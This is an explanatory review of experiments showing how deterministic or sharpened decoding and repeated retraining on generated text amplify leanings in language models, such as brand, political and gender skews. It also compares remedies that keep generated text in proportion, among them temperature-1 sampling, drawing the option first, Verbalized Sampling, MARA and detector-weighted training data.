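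The limit was no more helpful for imSitu, a collection of photos labeled by activity and participants. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which 60 to 80 percent of the photos showed women. Women appeared in 70 percent of these photos overall, but the first model labeled 90 percent of the people as female. After 16 rounds, that share rose to 97 percent when the model labeled 80 percent of the new photos, and to 95 percent when it labeled half of them. Activities with mostly men became more male. Most of the distortion came from the first model, which added 20 points before any feedback, while the following rounds added only 5 to 7.

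In another image test, the labels barely drifted, although the model also gave every image its most likely label. Half of the images showed dogs and the other half showed nine other classes. Over 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labeled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model labeled 80 percent of the added images, and by 0.3 points when it labeled half of them. These images are usually clear enough to have one right answer, so there are few uncertain cases that the model could label as dogs. Taori and Hashimoto also cite evidence that a classifier trained until it fits its data exactly tends to reproduce the label proportions among images that it can't tell apart.

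For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 sentences, some of them toxic, from web pages. In every round they added 5,000 sentences, and for 80 percent of these, GPT-2 wrote the second half. They ran the loop once with nucleus sampling at a top-p of 0.9 and once with a beam search of width 10. They counted quotation marks because repetitive outputs often contained many of them.

| Measure and decoding | First model | After 13 rounds |
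|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks per text, nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Toxic texts, nucleus sampling (percent) | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Toxic texts, beam search (percent) | 14.5 | 11.5 |

Before any retraining, beam search produced six times as many quotation marks as nucleus sampling. The retraining loop then more than doubled the number beam search produced, an increase that exceeded the theoretical limit. This is probably because Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model alone, and the true value can be larger.

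Toxicity fell under beam search. Only 23 percent of the texts in the human data were toxic, and sharpening makes less common options rarer. Repeated retraining can therefore reduce an unwanted trait as well as spread one.

Taori and Hashimoto also stabilized beam search by fine-tuning GPT-2 for five times as long, until it had nearly memorized its training sentences. The last model then produced 0.8 quotation marks per text instead of 5.7. A model that has memorized its training text assigns probabilities near 0 or 100 percent for each prompt. Sharpening hardly changes such probabilities, so the mix of prompts preserves the proportions. But the longer training made the model much worse at predicting the next token in new text, raising its perplexity from 32 to 599. A perplexity of 32 is equivalent to choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

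### Six decoding rules over nine rounds

*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* offers the most direct comparison of decoding rules. The researchers used GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a newer small model, and split Wikipedia articles into pieces of 512 tokens. They fine-tuned each model on this human text to get generation 0, which then generated a new second half for every piece from its first half. They trained a fresh copy of the original model only on those second halves to get generation 1, and repeated the process up to generation 9. The first halves used as prompts were always human-written.

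The diversity score in the table combines the shares of a text's two-, three- and four-word sequences that aren't repeats. Human text scored 89.

| Decoding rule | GPT-2, generation 0 | GPT-2, generation 9 | SmolLM2, generation 0 | SmolLM2, generation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 17 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 88 | 25 | 83 | 24 |
| Top-k of 50 | 85 | 70 | 83 | 57 |
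| Top-p of 0.95 | 92 | 87 | 87 | 47 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 95 | 99.8 | 91 | 92 |

Even at a temperature of 0.9, both models lost about 70 percent of their diversity, a larger effect than the two-option formula predicts. By the time generation 9 writes its text, the temperature has been applied ten times, which under the formula would turn a 60/40 leaning into only 76/24. But the diversity score measures repetition within a text, which can reinforce itself. Once a phrase has appeared, its probability often rises, so slight sharpening can start a loop, and the next model then trains on text that contains more loops. The drop from 88 to 25 therefore can't be used to predict how a brand's share would change.

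Truncation also became more harmful when the researchers repeated it. A top-p of 0.95 doesn't change a 60/40 choice between two tokens, but it removes the rarest options in every round, so the next model has no examples of them to learn from. GPT-2 kept most of its diversity with this setting, while SmolLM2 lost nearly half.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation affected the two models very differently. SmolLM2's score on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing on a scale up to 100, fell only from 91 to 84. GPT-2's score fell from 90 to 7, even though its diversity score rose, because its text was becoming more random. One likely cause is that older models such as GPT-2 overestimate the probability of unlikely tokens. Without truncation, some of those tokens enter the text in every round, and the next model learns them as normal. A temperature of 1 therefore preserves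 proportions only if the model had them roughly right to begin with.

Greedy decoding and beam search gave the worst results overall. Their texts were already repetitive in generation 0, and the models trained on them became much worse at predicting human text. The next table gives perplexity on human text, where lower is better.

| Decoding rule | GPT-2, generation 9 | SmolLM2, generation 9 |
|---|---|---|
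| Greedy | 83 | 90 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 78 | 89 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 45 | 24 |
| Top-k of 50 | 48 | 19 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 49 | 22 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 59 | 15 |

All the GPT-2 runs started at about 29 and all the SmolLM2 runs at about 13. Among the random methods, a temperature of 0.9 gave the best result for GPT-2 and the worst for SmolLM2.

### Beam search in the best-known collapse experiment

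Much of the public concern about model collapse goes back to a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia text. The model then predicted the 64 tokens following each 64-token block, using beam search with a width of 5, and they trained the next generation on its predictions. The first fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 34 on human text. Training only on generated data raised this by 20 to 28 points.

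Shumailov and colleagues list three sources of error in their theory: samples of limited size, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. In their simplest mathematical case, each generation draws random samples from the previous one, and rare options disappear when a sample happens to miss them. But they used beam search in their experiment, which would remove less likely options even with unlimited data and perfect learning, so the experiment can't separate the three sources of error from the effect of decoding.

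The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how fast models would decline if they trained on randomly sampled text. In the later comparison of six decoding rules, nine rounds of beam search raised SmolLM2's perplexity by 76 points, while unmodified sampling raised it by 1.4. The difference was smaller for GPT-2, whose perplexity rose by 49 points with beam search and 29 with unmodified sampling. GPT-2's result also shows that model collapse doesn't require beam search, so the earlier experiment's decoding method doesn't invalidate its basic finding.

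Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round. However, those models made ten passes over the data instead of five, so human text may not explain the whole difference. Perplexity might also barely change when a model's recommendations become one-sided, because it averages over all the tokens in a text. In the two-brand loop, greedy decoding with 10 percent human text still raises the model's leaning toward A from 60 percent to 96 percent, and every article it writes recommends A.

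### Political slant over ten rounds

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tracked something closer to a leaning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 articles about US politics, with equal numbers from left-leaning, center and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a continuation of each 64-token block in every article. The researchers joined each article's continuations into a new article, trained the next model on the new collection and repeated this up to generation 10. They used a classifier trained on other news articles to label the political leaning of the generated articles.

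Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labeled 47 percent of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning, 48 percent as center and only about 5 percent as left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7 percent. It peaked at 67.6 percent in generation 6 and then leveled off. The center share stayed near 35 percent, so almost all of the right-leaning gain came from the left-leaning share.

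Wang and colleagues generated all the text deterministically to make the experiment reproducible. The arithmetic predicts a growing majority under such decoding, but they did not compare it with random sampling, so how much the decoding contributed is unknown. The later figures are less reliable than the early ones because the text was largely incoherent by generation 10, and a classifier trained on real news may label such text poorly.

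Some of the slant appeared before the loop began. In an article on immigration, the model consistently replaced "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal immigrants", starting with generation 0, which was trained only on human articles. Deterministic decoding could cause this kind of change if one term is slightly more probable than the other.

Human text helped more than the two-brand formula would suggest. When Wang and colleagues included 10 percent of the real articles in each round, the right-leaning share was 41.9 percent in generation 10. When they kept all the earlier datasets and added the new one, it was 42.7 percent. Both are below the starting point of 53.7 percent and closer to the one-third share in the balanced human data. One reason may be that the model always continued blocks of real articles, which already set much of the political direction and left fewer open choices than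 a request to write an article from scratch.

Longer training, which had stabilized beam search for Taori and Hashimoto, worked less well here. It slowed the shift to the right in early generations but not in later ones, and it made the text worse. One difference is that 20 percent of the new sentences in Taori and Hashimoto's loop had human endings, while this loop had no new human text.

In a second version, Wang and colleagues started from center articles only. Even when they kept 10 percent of the real articles, the center share of the output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent, and they concluded that keeping human text doesn't always prevent bias amplification. But all the original articles were center articles, so the result can also be read as the model moving toward the proportions in its human data without exceeding them.

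They also argue that political drift and the decline in quality have different causes. Of 9,216 neurons in GPT-2, 3,243 had weight changes that correlated with political leaning and 1,033 had changes that correlated with text quality, but only 389 were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is close to what separate causes would produce, though this evidence is only correlational.

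### Gender stereotypes at a temperature of 0.9

A more recent loop used random sampling. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on short biographies of people in 28 professions. In the main version, the model read the first 30 tokens of each biography and wrote the rest at a temperature of 0.9, so nearly half of the text was still human-written. They then tested how well each model could identify the professions of men and women from real biographies, and combined the differences between the two groups into a gap score.

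The score was 13.2 after training on human text. It rose to 19.4 when Proskurina and colleagues continued training the same model for five rounds, and reached 17.9 when they restarted from the same earlier model in every round. With restarts, nearly all of the increase came in the first round, and the score then fluctuated without a clear trend. The changes generally strengthened existing stereotypes. The model became relatively better at recognizing nurses who were women and professors who were men.

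The gap didn't always keep growing. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, and the researchers again kept training the same model. The gap score rose to 18.8 by the second round, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's overall accuracy at recognizing professions had also fallen, from 80 percent to 72, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the model had become fairer.

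Proskurina and colleagues generated text at temperatures of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, but only to compare it with human writing. They chose 0.9 for the loop because it gave the best balance between variety and similarity to human text, so their results don't show whether a lower temperature would have widened the gap faster.

None of these experiments tracked a slight brand leaning across generations at different temperatures, so the formula that divides the log-odds by T in each round still needs a direct test on language models. A simple, small test would train a model on 600 articles that recommend A and 400 that recommend B, then run one loop at a temperature of 1 and another at 0.7. With no human text added after the start, the formula predicts that after five rounds A's share will remain near 60 percent in the first loop and reach 92 percent in the second.

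### Tracing Elias and the lighthouse

A published training set lets researchers compare a real model's habits with the text it learned from. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) did this in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* for the recurring story of Elias and the lighthouse. They collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using five minimal prompts such as "Write a story". "Lighthouse" appeared in 51 percent of the stories, "Elias" in 26.5 percent, and at least one word from a list of eleven in 88.3 percent.

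The pattern was rare in every human source the researchers checked. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The researchers then searched OLMo 3's public training data. Its post-training data contained 78,958 stories, and 3,053 of them (3.9 percent) included at least one of the eleven words. The list also includes "baker", "mayor" and "librarian", so the count is not limited to stories that mention Elias or lighthouses.

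The rise from 3.9 to 88.3 percent may overstate the amplification, because the two figures come from different kinds of requests. The training stories included fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and cartoons, which users presumably asked for by name, while the generated stories answered requests with no details. The 88.3 percent should be compared with the share of lighthouse stories among training examples with equally bare requests, which could be far above 3.9 percent.

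Preference training may have contributed. The eleven words occurred in 3.0 percent of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 percent of those for DPO and 10.9 percent of those for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training also steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, but they left this for future work. If they are right, the lighthouse may have become more common mainly because alternatives were removed, much as tight truncation helps the most likely option when it has many unlikely alternatives.

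This case is also a partial example of models learning from other models. About three quarters of the OLMo 3 stories came from datasets based on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so an earlier model probably wrote many of them. But only 2.6 percent of those stories contained any of the eleven words, a lower share than in most of the other sources. The study compares training data with finished models and doesn't isolate the effect of decoding or of repeated retraining.

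### Synthetic text that developers make on purpose

Developers now generate very large amounts of training text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company DatologyAI produced over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large's training data. The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about 40 percent. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a synthetic dataset of 486 billion tokens.

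Unlike the output in a closed loop, most of this text starts from existing documents. About 6.5 trillion of the Trinity tokens came from rephrasing selected web pages, and FinePhrase also consists of rephrased web text. If a page recommends brand B, a faithful rephrasing will recommend B at almost any temperature. So if 600 of a thousand pages recommend A and 400 recommend B, the rephrased pages would have about the same split. The split could still change if page selection favored one brand, or if the rephrasing model left out some brand names.

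Two papers that give their decoding settings used random sampling. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 to rephrase documents, turn them into questions and answers, and write textbook chapters from outlines. A chapter leaves the model more choices than a rephrased page does. If an outline mentioned no brand, one round at these settings would turn a 60/40 leaning into 64/36. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) rephrased web documents as Wikipedia-style articles at a temperature of 1 and mixed the articles with the originals.

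These settings are much milder than the beam search and greedy decoding behind the worst laboratory results. But they come from research papers and may not represent what large commercial developers do. The models that generated the text were also assistants, so preference training may already have made their choices one-sided before temperature had any effect.

### Machine-written text on the web

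Developers also collect machine-written text without meaning to. For the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on English-language Common Crawl pages in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, over a third did. False alarms probably explain only a small part of this, because the detector flagged about 1 percent of .com pages in 2021.

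*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar estimate for an earlier date. It estimated from Internet Archive samples that about 35 percent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Both groups used detectors from the company Pangram, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be.

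Dolezal and colleagues also compared pairs of pages by meaning and found that average similarity was 33 percent higher among AI pages than among the others. One-sided models could explain this, but so could people using AI for a narrower range of subjects. The researchers found no significant evidence that writing styles across the web were converging.

They expect this text to affect pretraining more than post-training, because developers mostly create new data for the later stages. But models also write much of that new data, including the reasoning examples for Olmo 3 Think.

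Suppose the synthetic share of text about running shoes matched these estimates, and all the synthetic text came from earlier models in a single loop. With a synthetic share of 10 percent and a temperature of 0.7, a model's leaning toward A would settle at 60.5 percent instead of 60. With a share of 35 percent, it would settle at about 63 percent. Greedy decoding would raise those figures to 64 and 74 percent. Even 74 percent is well short of the near-total dominance in loops without human text.

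The share in shoe reviews could be much higher than the average, though, because product recommendations mostly appear on commercial sites. In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 9.4 percent of .com pages, compared with about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages.

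## Ways to keep generated text in proportion

A publisher who wants a thousand shoe articles to keep to a model's 60/40 split has to correct the step that distorted it. Changing the decoding settings helps if decoding caused the problem, but if preference training has pushed the model to 99/1, the publisher needs different prompts or more training. These remedies restore the model's own leaning or produce proportions that someone has chosen. They don't remove the leaning or show whether 60/40 was the right split.

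### Sampling at a temperature of 1

The simplest remedy is to sample at a temperature of 1, with no truncation, beam search or voting. An ordinary left-to-right model then recommends A as often as its probabilities imply, though its text is somewhat less coherent.

Sampling at the model's own probabilities helps only if those probabilities are still spread out. A model that gives one option a 99 percent probability will name it in about 990 of a thousand articles. Raising the temperature evens out that choice, but also every other choice in the text. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models and traced the loss of variety to the models' probabilities as well as the sampling rule. The models put too much probability on a few good continuations and spread the rest over a long tail of good and bad ones, so a setting loose enough to include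 more of the good ones also includes nonsense.

Temperature also can't change which option is most likely. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent, which no temperature can bring below 50 percent. The researchers also tested 100 targets from other families of distributions. They used the correct answer to pick the best temperature for each target, but this removed only 19 percent of the error.

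### Drawing the option first

Fork-First Sampling, which Che and colleagues designed for diffusion language models, settles the fork before the model writes anything else. This avoids the sampler bias that they had measured in those models. For a story about a manager, it works like this:

1. The software runs the network once on a fully masked story and reads off the probabilities of "she", "he" and "they".
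2. It draws one of the three from a target distribution.
3. It writes that pronoun where the network most expects the subject of a sentence.
4. The usual sampler fills in the rest of the story.

Che and colleagues' faithful mode uses the model's own probabilities as the target. The fair mode gives "she" and "he" equal shares and leaves the share for "they" unchanged.

In the fair mode, the overall share of female protagonists came within 0.6 percentage points of 50 percent for LLaDA and within 1.4 points for Dream, compared with 11.6 and 6.8 points for the default samplers. Fluency, which another model rated from 1 to 5, rose by 0.42 points for LLaDA and 0.28 for Dream. At least 98 percent of stories kept the gender the software had drawn. The method needs one extra run of the network, which adds about 2 percent to the computation for a story written in 48 steps. Stories from the same prompt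 became slightly more alike in wording.

The method also works with greedy decoding, because the draw supplies the randomness. Under greedy decoding, LLaDA's stories came within 0.4 points of the target and Dream's within 2.4.

Che and colleagues tested the method only on diffusion models and on choices that depend on a single token, such as a pronoun, whereas many brand names take several tokens. With an ordinary model, the publisher can get much the same effect by having a random-number generator pick the brand, with a 60 percent chance of A, and then asking the model for an article that recommends it. The proportions will be right at any temperature, apart from chance variation. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that when the distribution is already specified, a random-number generator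 is exact and uses less compute than a language model.

Specifying a detail in the prompt can change other aspects of the text. When Che and colleagues specified the protagonist's gender, they also met the 50/50 target, but fluency fell by 0.55 points for LLaDA and 0.20 for Dream. The share of stories that remarked on the protagonist's gender as unusual rose from under 0.5 percent to about 3 percent. A general instruction not to infer gender from the occupation worked less well because about half of the stories left the gender unstated.

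### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A publisher who doesn't know the options in advance can ask the model for them. In Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for five responses, each with a numeric probability. They suggest this works because a model narrowed by preference training still gives the most typical reply to each prompt, which is a stock joke when the user requests one joke and a varied set when the user requests a distribution of jokes.

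In tests on poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity of meaning as direct prompting. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model at each stage of post-training. After DPO, poems from direct prompts kept 23.8 percent of the base model's diversity, while poems from Verbalized Sampling kept 66.8 percent.

Much of the gain from Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for several answers at once, with or without probabilities. Human raters scored the variety of pairs of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for direct prompts, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. For stories, though, the plain request for several scored about the same as direct prompting. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling had no overall advantage over a plain request for all possible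 answers. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 93 percent of the possibilities with the plain request and 87 percent with Verbalized Sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92 and 94 percent.

Varied output can still have the wrong proportions, and there is less evidence on proportions than on variety. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with a probability for each, and averaged the results over ten trials. The KL divergence between these probabilities and the states' frequencies in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text, was 0.12. For two brands, a divergence of 0.12 is roughly the difference between a 60/40 split and an 82/18 split, but over 50 states it can come from many small errors. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for Claude's training text.

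To keep a 60/40 split between A and B, the software also has to draw from the list according to the probabilities the model wrote. If the model lists each brand once and the software picks between them with equal chance, each brand is chosen 50 percent of the time. One version of the prompt asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, which is useful for unusual stories but would rule out both brands here.

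The method lowers quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, and lowers it further if the prompt asks for too many responses at once. It also depends on whether the model can describe the right distribution, as GPT-4o could in the tests by Jang and colleagues. When Arabi and colleagues tried it on their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the stated probabilities were as wrong as the model's ordinary answers, and the error fell only from 0.589 to 0.518.

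### Varying the wording

Varying the prompt can also produce more varied answers. Jang and colleagues tried this in simulated surveys, with GPT-4o answering as 100 different people. For each person, they randomly chose one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three ways of placing the person's description in the prompt. The average distance from the real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36, with no extra calls to the model.

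Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect, so the changes have to be more than cosmetic. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans also followed the real gap more closely than before, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variety wasn't just noise. Jang and colleagues don't know why a new order or phrasing changes an answer that is otherwise fixed.

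Open-ended questions have no options to reorder, but paraphrasing alone made the answers of four open models considerably more varied. The publisher could therefore rotate through many wordings of the shoe request. This does little if A leads under all of them. The choice of wordings also affects the result. If half of them mention trail running, a brand known for trail shoes will appear more often.

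### Training for equal shares

Developers can change the probabilities themselves. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which raises the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. Developers first set a threshold for a good answer. Within each batch, the software finds the good answer z to which the reference model gives the highest probability. Every good answer y then gets the reward

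R(z) + β × ln(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

and the other answers keep their original rewards. The added term exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so at the optimum all good answers are equally likely. With a β of 0.01 and a 60/40 leaning, B's reward ends up 0.004 higher than A's, and training moves the split to 50/50. MARA therefore doesn't preserve a leaning of 60/40. It also equalizes whole texts, not brands, so if there were three good texts about A and one about B, A would get 75 percent.

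MARA, the change in rewards that kept both answers in use in many runs of the test where a model had to pick 1 or 2, had less clear results in open-ended chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and counted the meaningfully different answers per prompt. The model averaged 3.88 and 3.96 with two standard methods, and 4.14 and 4.62 with two versions of MARA. Each average has a standard error of about 0.25, so the smaller gain could easily be chance. A separate measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 before training to about 0.19 after each of the four methods. MARA's answers scored higher for quality than those of the standard methods when rated with a reward model that hadn't been used in training.

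### Training models to sample stated distributions

A model can also learn to follow proportions given in the prompt. The method of Arabi and colleagues, from September 2026, builds on a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Giving the whole group one score for matching the target would teach the model nothing, because no answer would then be above average. Instead, each answer gets its own reward:

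2 × (target share of the option − the option's share among the other answers)

Suppose the target is 60 percent for A, and 51 of 64 answers name A. Each of those answers gets a reward of about −0.39, and each answer that names B gets about +0.42. Training then makes B more likely until the shares match the target.

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on standard probability distributions and tested it on five families of distributions it had not seen. The table gives the median total variation distance from the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance, and percentage scores on a general knowledge test (MMLU) and a test of following instructions (IFEval).

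| Method | Sampling error | Knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 0.518 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2 | 28.1 |
| Reward for each answer | 0.376 | 58.3 | 52.8 |

The new method removed 36 percent of the error and left general ability almost unchanged. It did better on tasks closer to its training. After training on survey opinions and on draws of colored balls from an urn, it removed 80 to 92 percent of the error on new prompts of the same kinds. When the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, it still removed 56 to 69 percent, but this version lowered the knowledge score by 2.1 points. Training took one to three hours on one graphics processor.

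Baldelli and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to teach 12 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, to produce random numbers from named distributions. The models' error on unseen distributions fell by a median factor of two to four. Their answers to open requests, such as naming a random city, also became more varied. For the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, the share of distinct answers rose from 6 percent to as much as 40 percent. The main drawback was that arithmetic scores fell substantially. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, also gave more varied but less useful answers on a test of open-ended writing.

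Both methods need a person to specify the proportions or a model to infer them. Arabi and colleagues worked only with lists of possible answers and left free-form text, such as an article about shoes, to future work.

### Protecting the next model's training data

Keeping enough human text in the training data limits how much a later model learns from sharpened articles. Suppose a developer wants a model's leaning toward A to settle at no more than 62 percent when human writers favor A by 60 to 40. If earlier models wrote at a temperature of 0.7, up to 29 percent of the relevant text can be synthetic, which means at least about 2.4 human articles for each synthetic one. If they decoded greedily, the limit is 5 percent, or 19 human articles for each synthetic one.

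Developers often can't tell which articles people wrote. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* proposes using a detector to decide how often each text enters the training set. The detector estimates the probability q that a machine wrote the text, and the text gets a weight proportional to (1 − q)^b, where b corrects for the detector's tendency to label too much text as machine-written. The software then draws texts at random according to these weights, using no text more than ten times.

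The researchers repeated this over nine rounds with GPT-2 and SmolLM2. With equal amounts of human and synthetic text in the pool, the final models' perplexity on human text was 1.5 to 26 percent lower than after training on everything. It was also lower than after training on the human text alone, so some of the synthetic text was useful. The detector was right about 95 percent of the time on familiar kinds of text, but only 86 percent on new subjects and text from GPT-4, a model it had not seen. In some tests with SmolLM2, variety improved while similarity to human writing fell by 10 to 13 percent.

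The paper covers only fine-tuning of two small models and doesn't measure leanings. A detector could even create a leaning, because if human reviews of B read more like machine text than human reviews of A, the weighting would remove more reviews of B.

It would also help if synthetic datasets came with a record of the temperature and the rule for keeping tokens, which Che and colleagues recommend reporting in fairness tests of diffusion models. If a dataset recommends A in 64 percent of its articles and the recorded temperature is 0.7, a developer can calculate that the model leaned 60/40, assuming one simple choice per article, and remove the surplus articles. This is impossible with greedy decoding, because a thousand articles recommending A could come from a leaning of 51 percent or 99 percent. But the developer would at least know from the record not to treat them as a thousand separate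 recommendations.

### Auditing a leaning

The publisher needs to know the model's leaning before choosing a remedy, and a single answer gives almost no information about it. The most direct check is to stop the text just before the brand name and read the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Some commercial interfaces allow this, and Jang and colleagues could read the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4o. But the result applies only to one opening, so the publisher needs to repeat the check with many openings sampled from the model.

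Che and colleagues measured a diffusion model's leaning from a single run of the network on a masked story. Measuring it from 120 finished stories took 11,520 runs. The two methods ranked the leanings for 60 occupations almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream.

If the publisher can't see the model's probabilities, it has to count answers. For a 60 percent leaning, 100 independent answers give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 1,000 give about 3. If B never appears in 300 answers, its share is probably below 1 percent.

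Those answers should come from many prompts. Suppose A's leaning is spread evenly between 30 and 90 percent across different wordings of the prompt. A thousand answers to one prompt give a precise figure for that prompt, but that figure may be 30 points from the average across prompts. Fifty answers to each of 20 prompts give a margin of error of about 8 points for the average, and one answer to each of a thousand prompts reduces it to 3.

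A publisher can measure how much decoding adds to the one-sidedness by running the count twice, once with its usual settings and once at a temperature of 1 without truncation. Asking the model for its own percentages can't replace the count, because models' outputs often don't match the proportions they state.

### Deciding which proportions are right

The remedies can produce different results from the same model. If the model gives one shoe brand a 20 percent probability and sixteen others 5 percent each, faithful sampling keeps the favorite at 20 percent, while equal shares would cut it to about 6. A publisher could also match market shares or customer survey results. Each target has a drawback. For example, equal shares give a poor shoe as much space as a good one, and the model's own leaning may reflect paid reviews. Whatever the target, the software should choose only from shoes that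 meet the reader's needs.

Che and colleagues call their 50/50 target "a normative choice". They warn that the same method can impose a skewed distribution and recommend that anyone who uses it disclose the target. For example, a publisher paid by A's maker could set A's share to 90 percent, and someone who read only one article would not notice.
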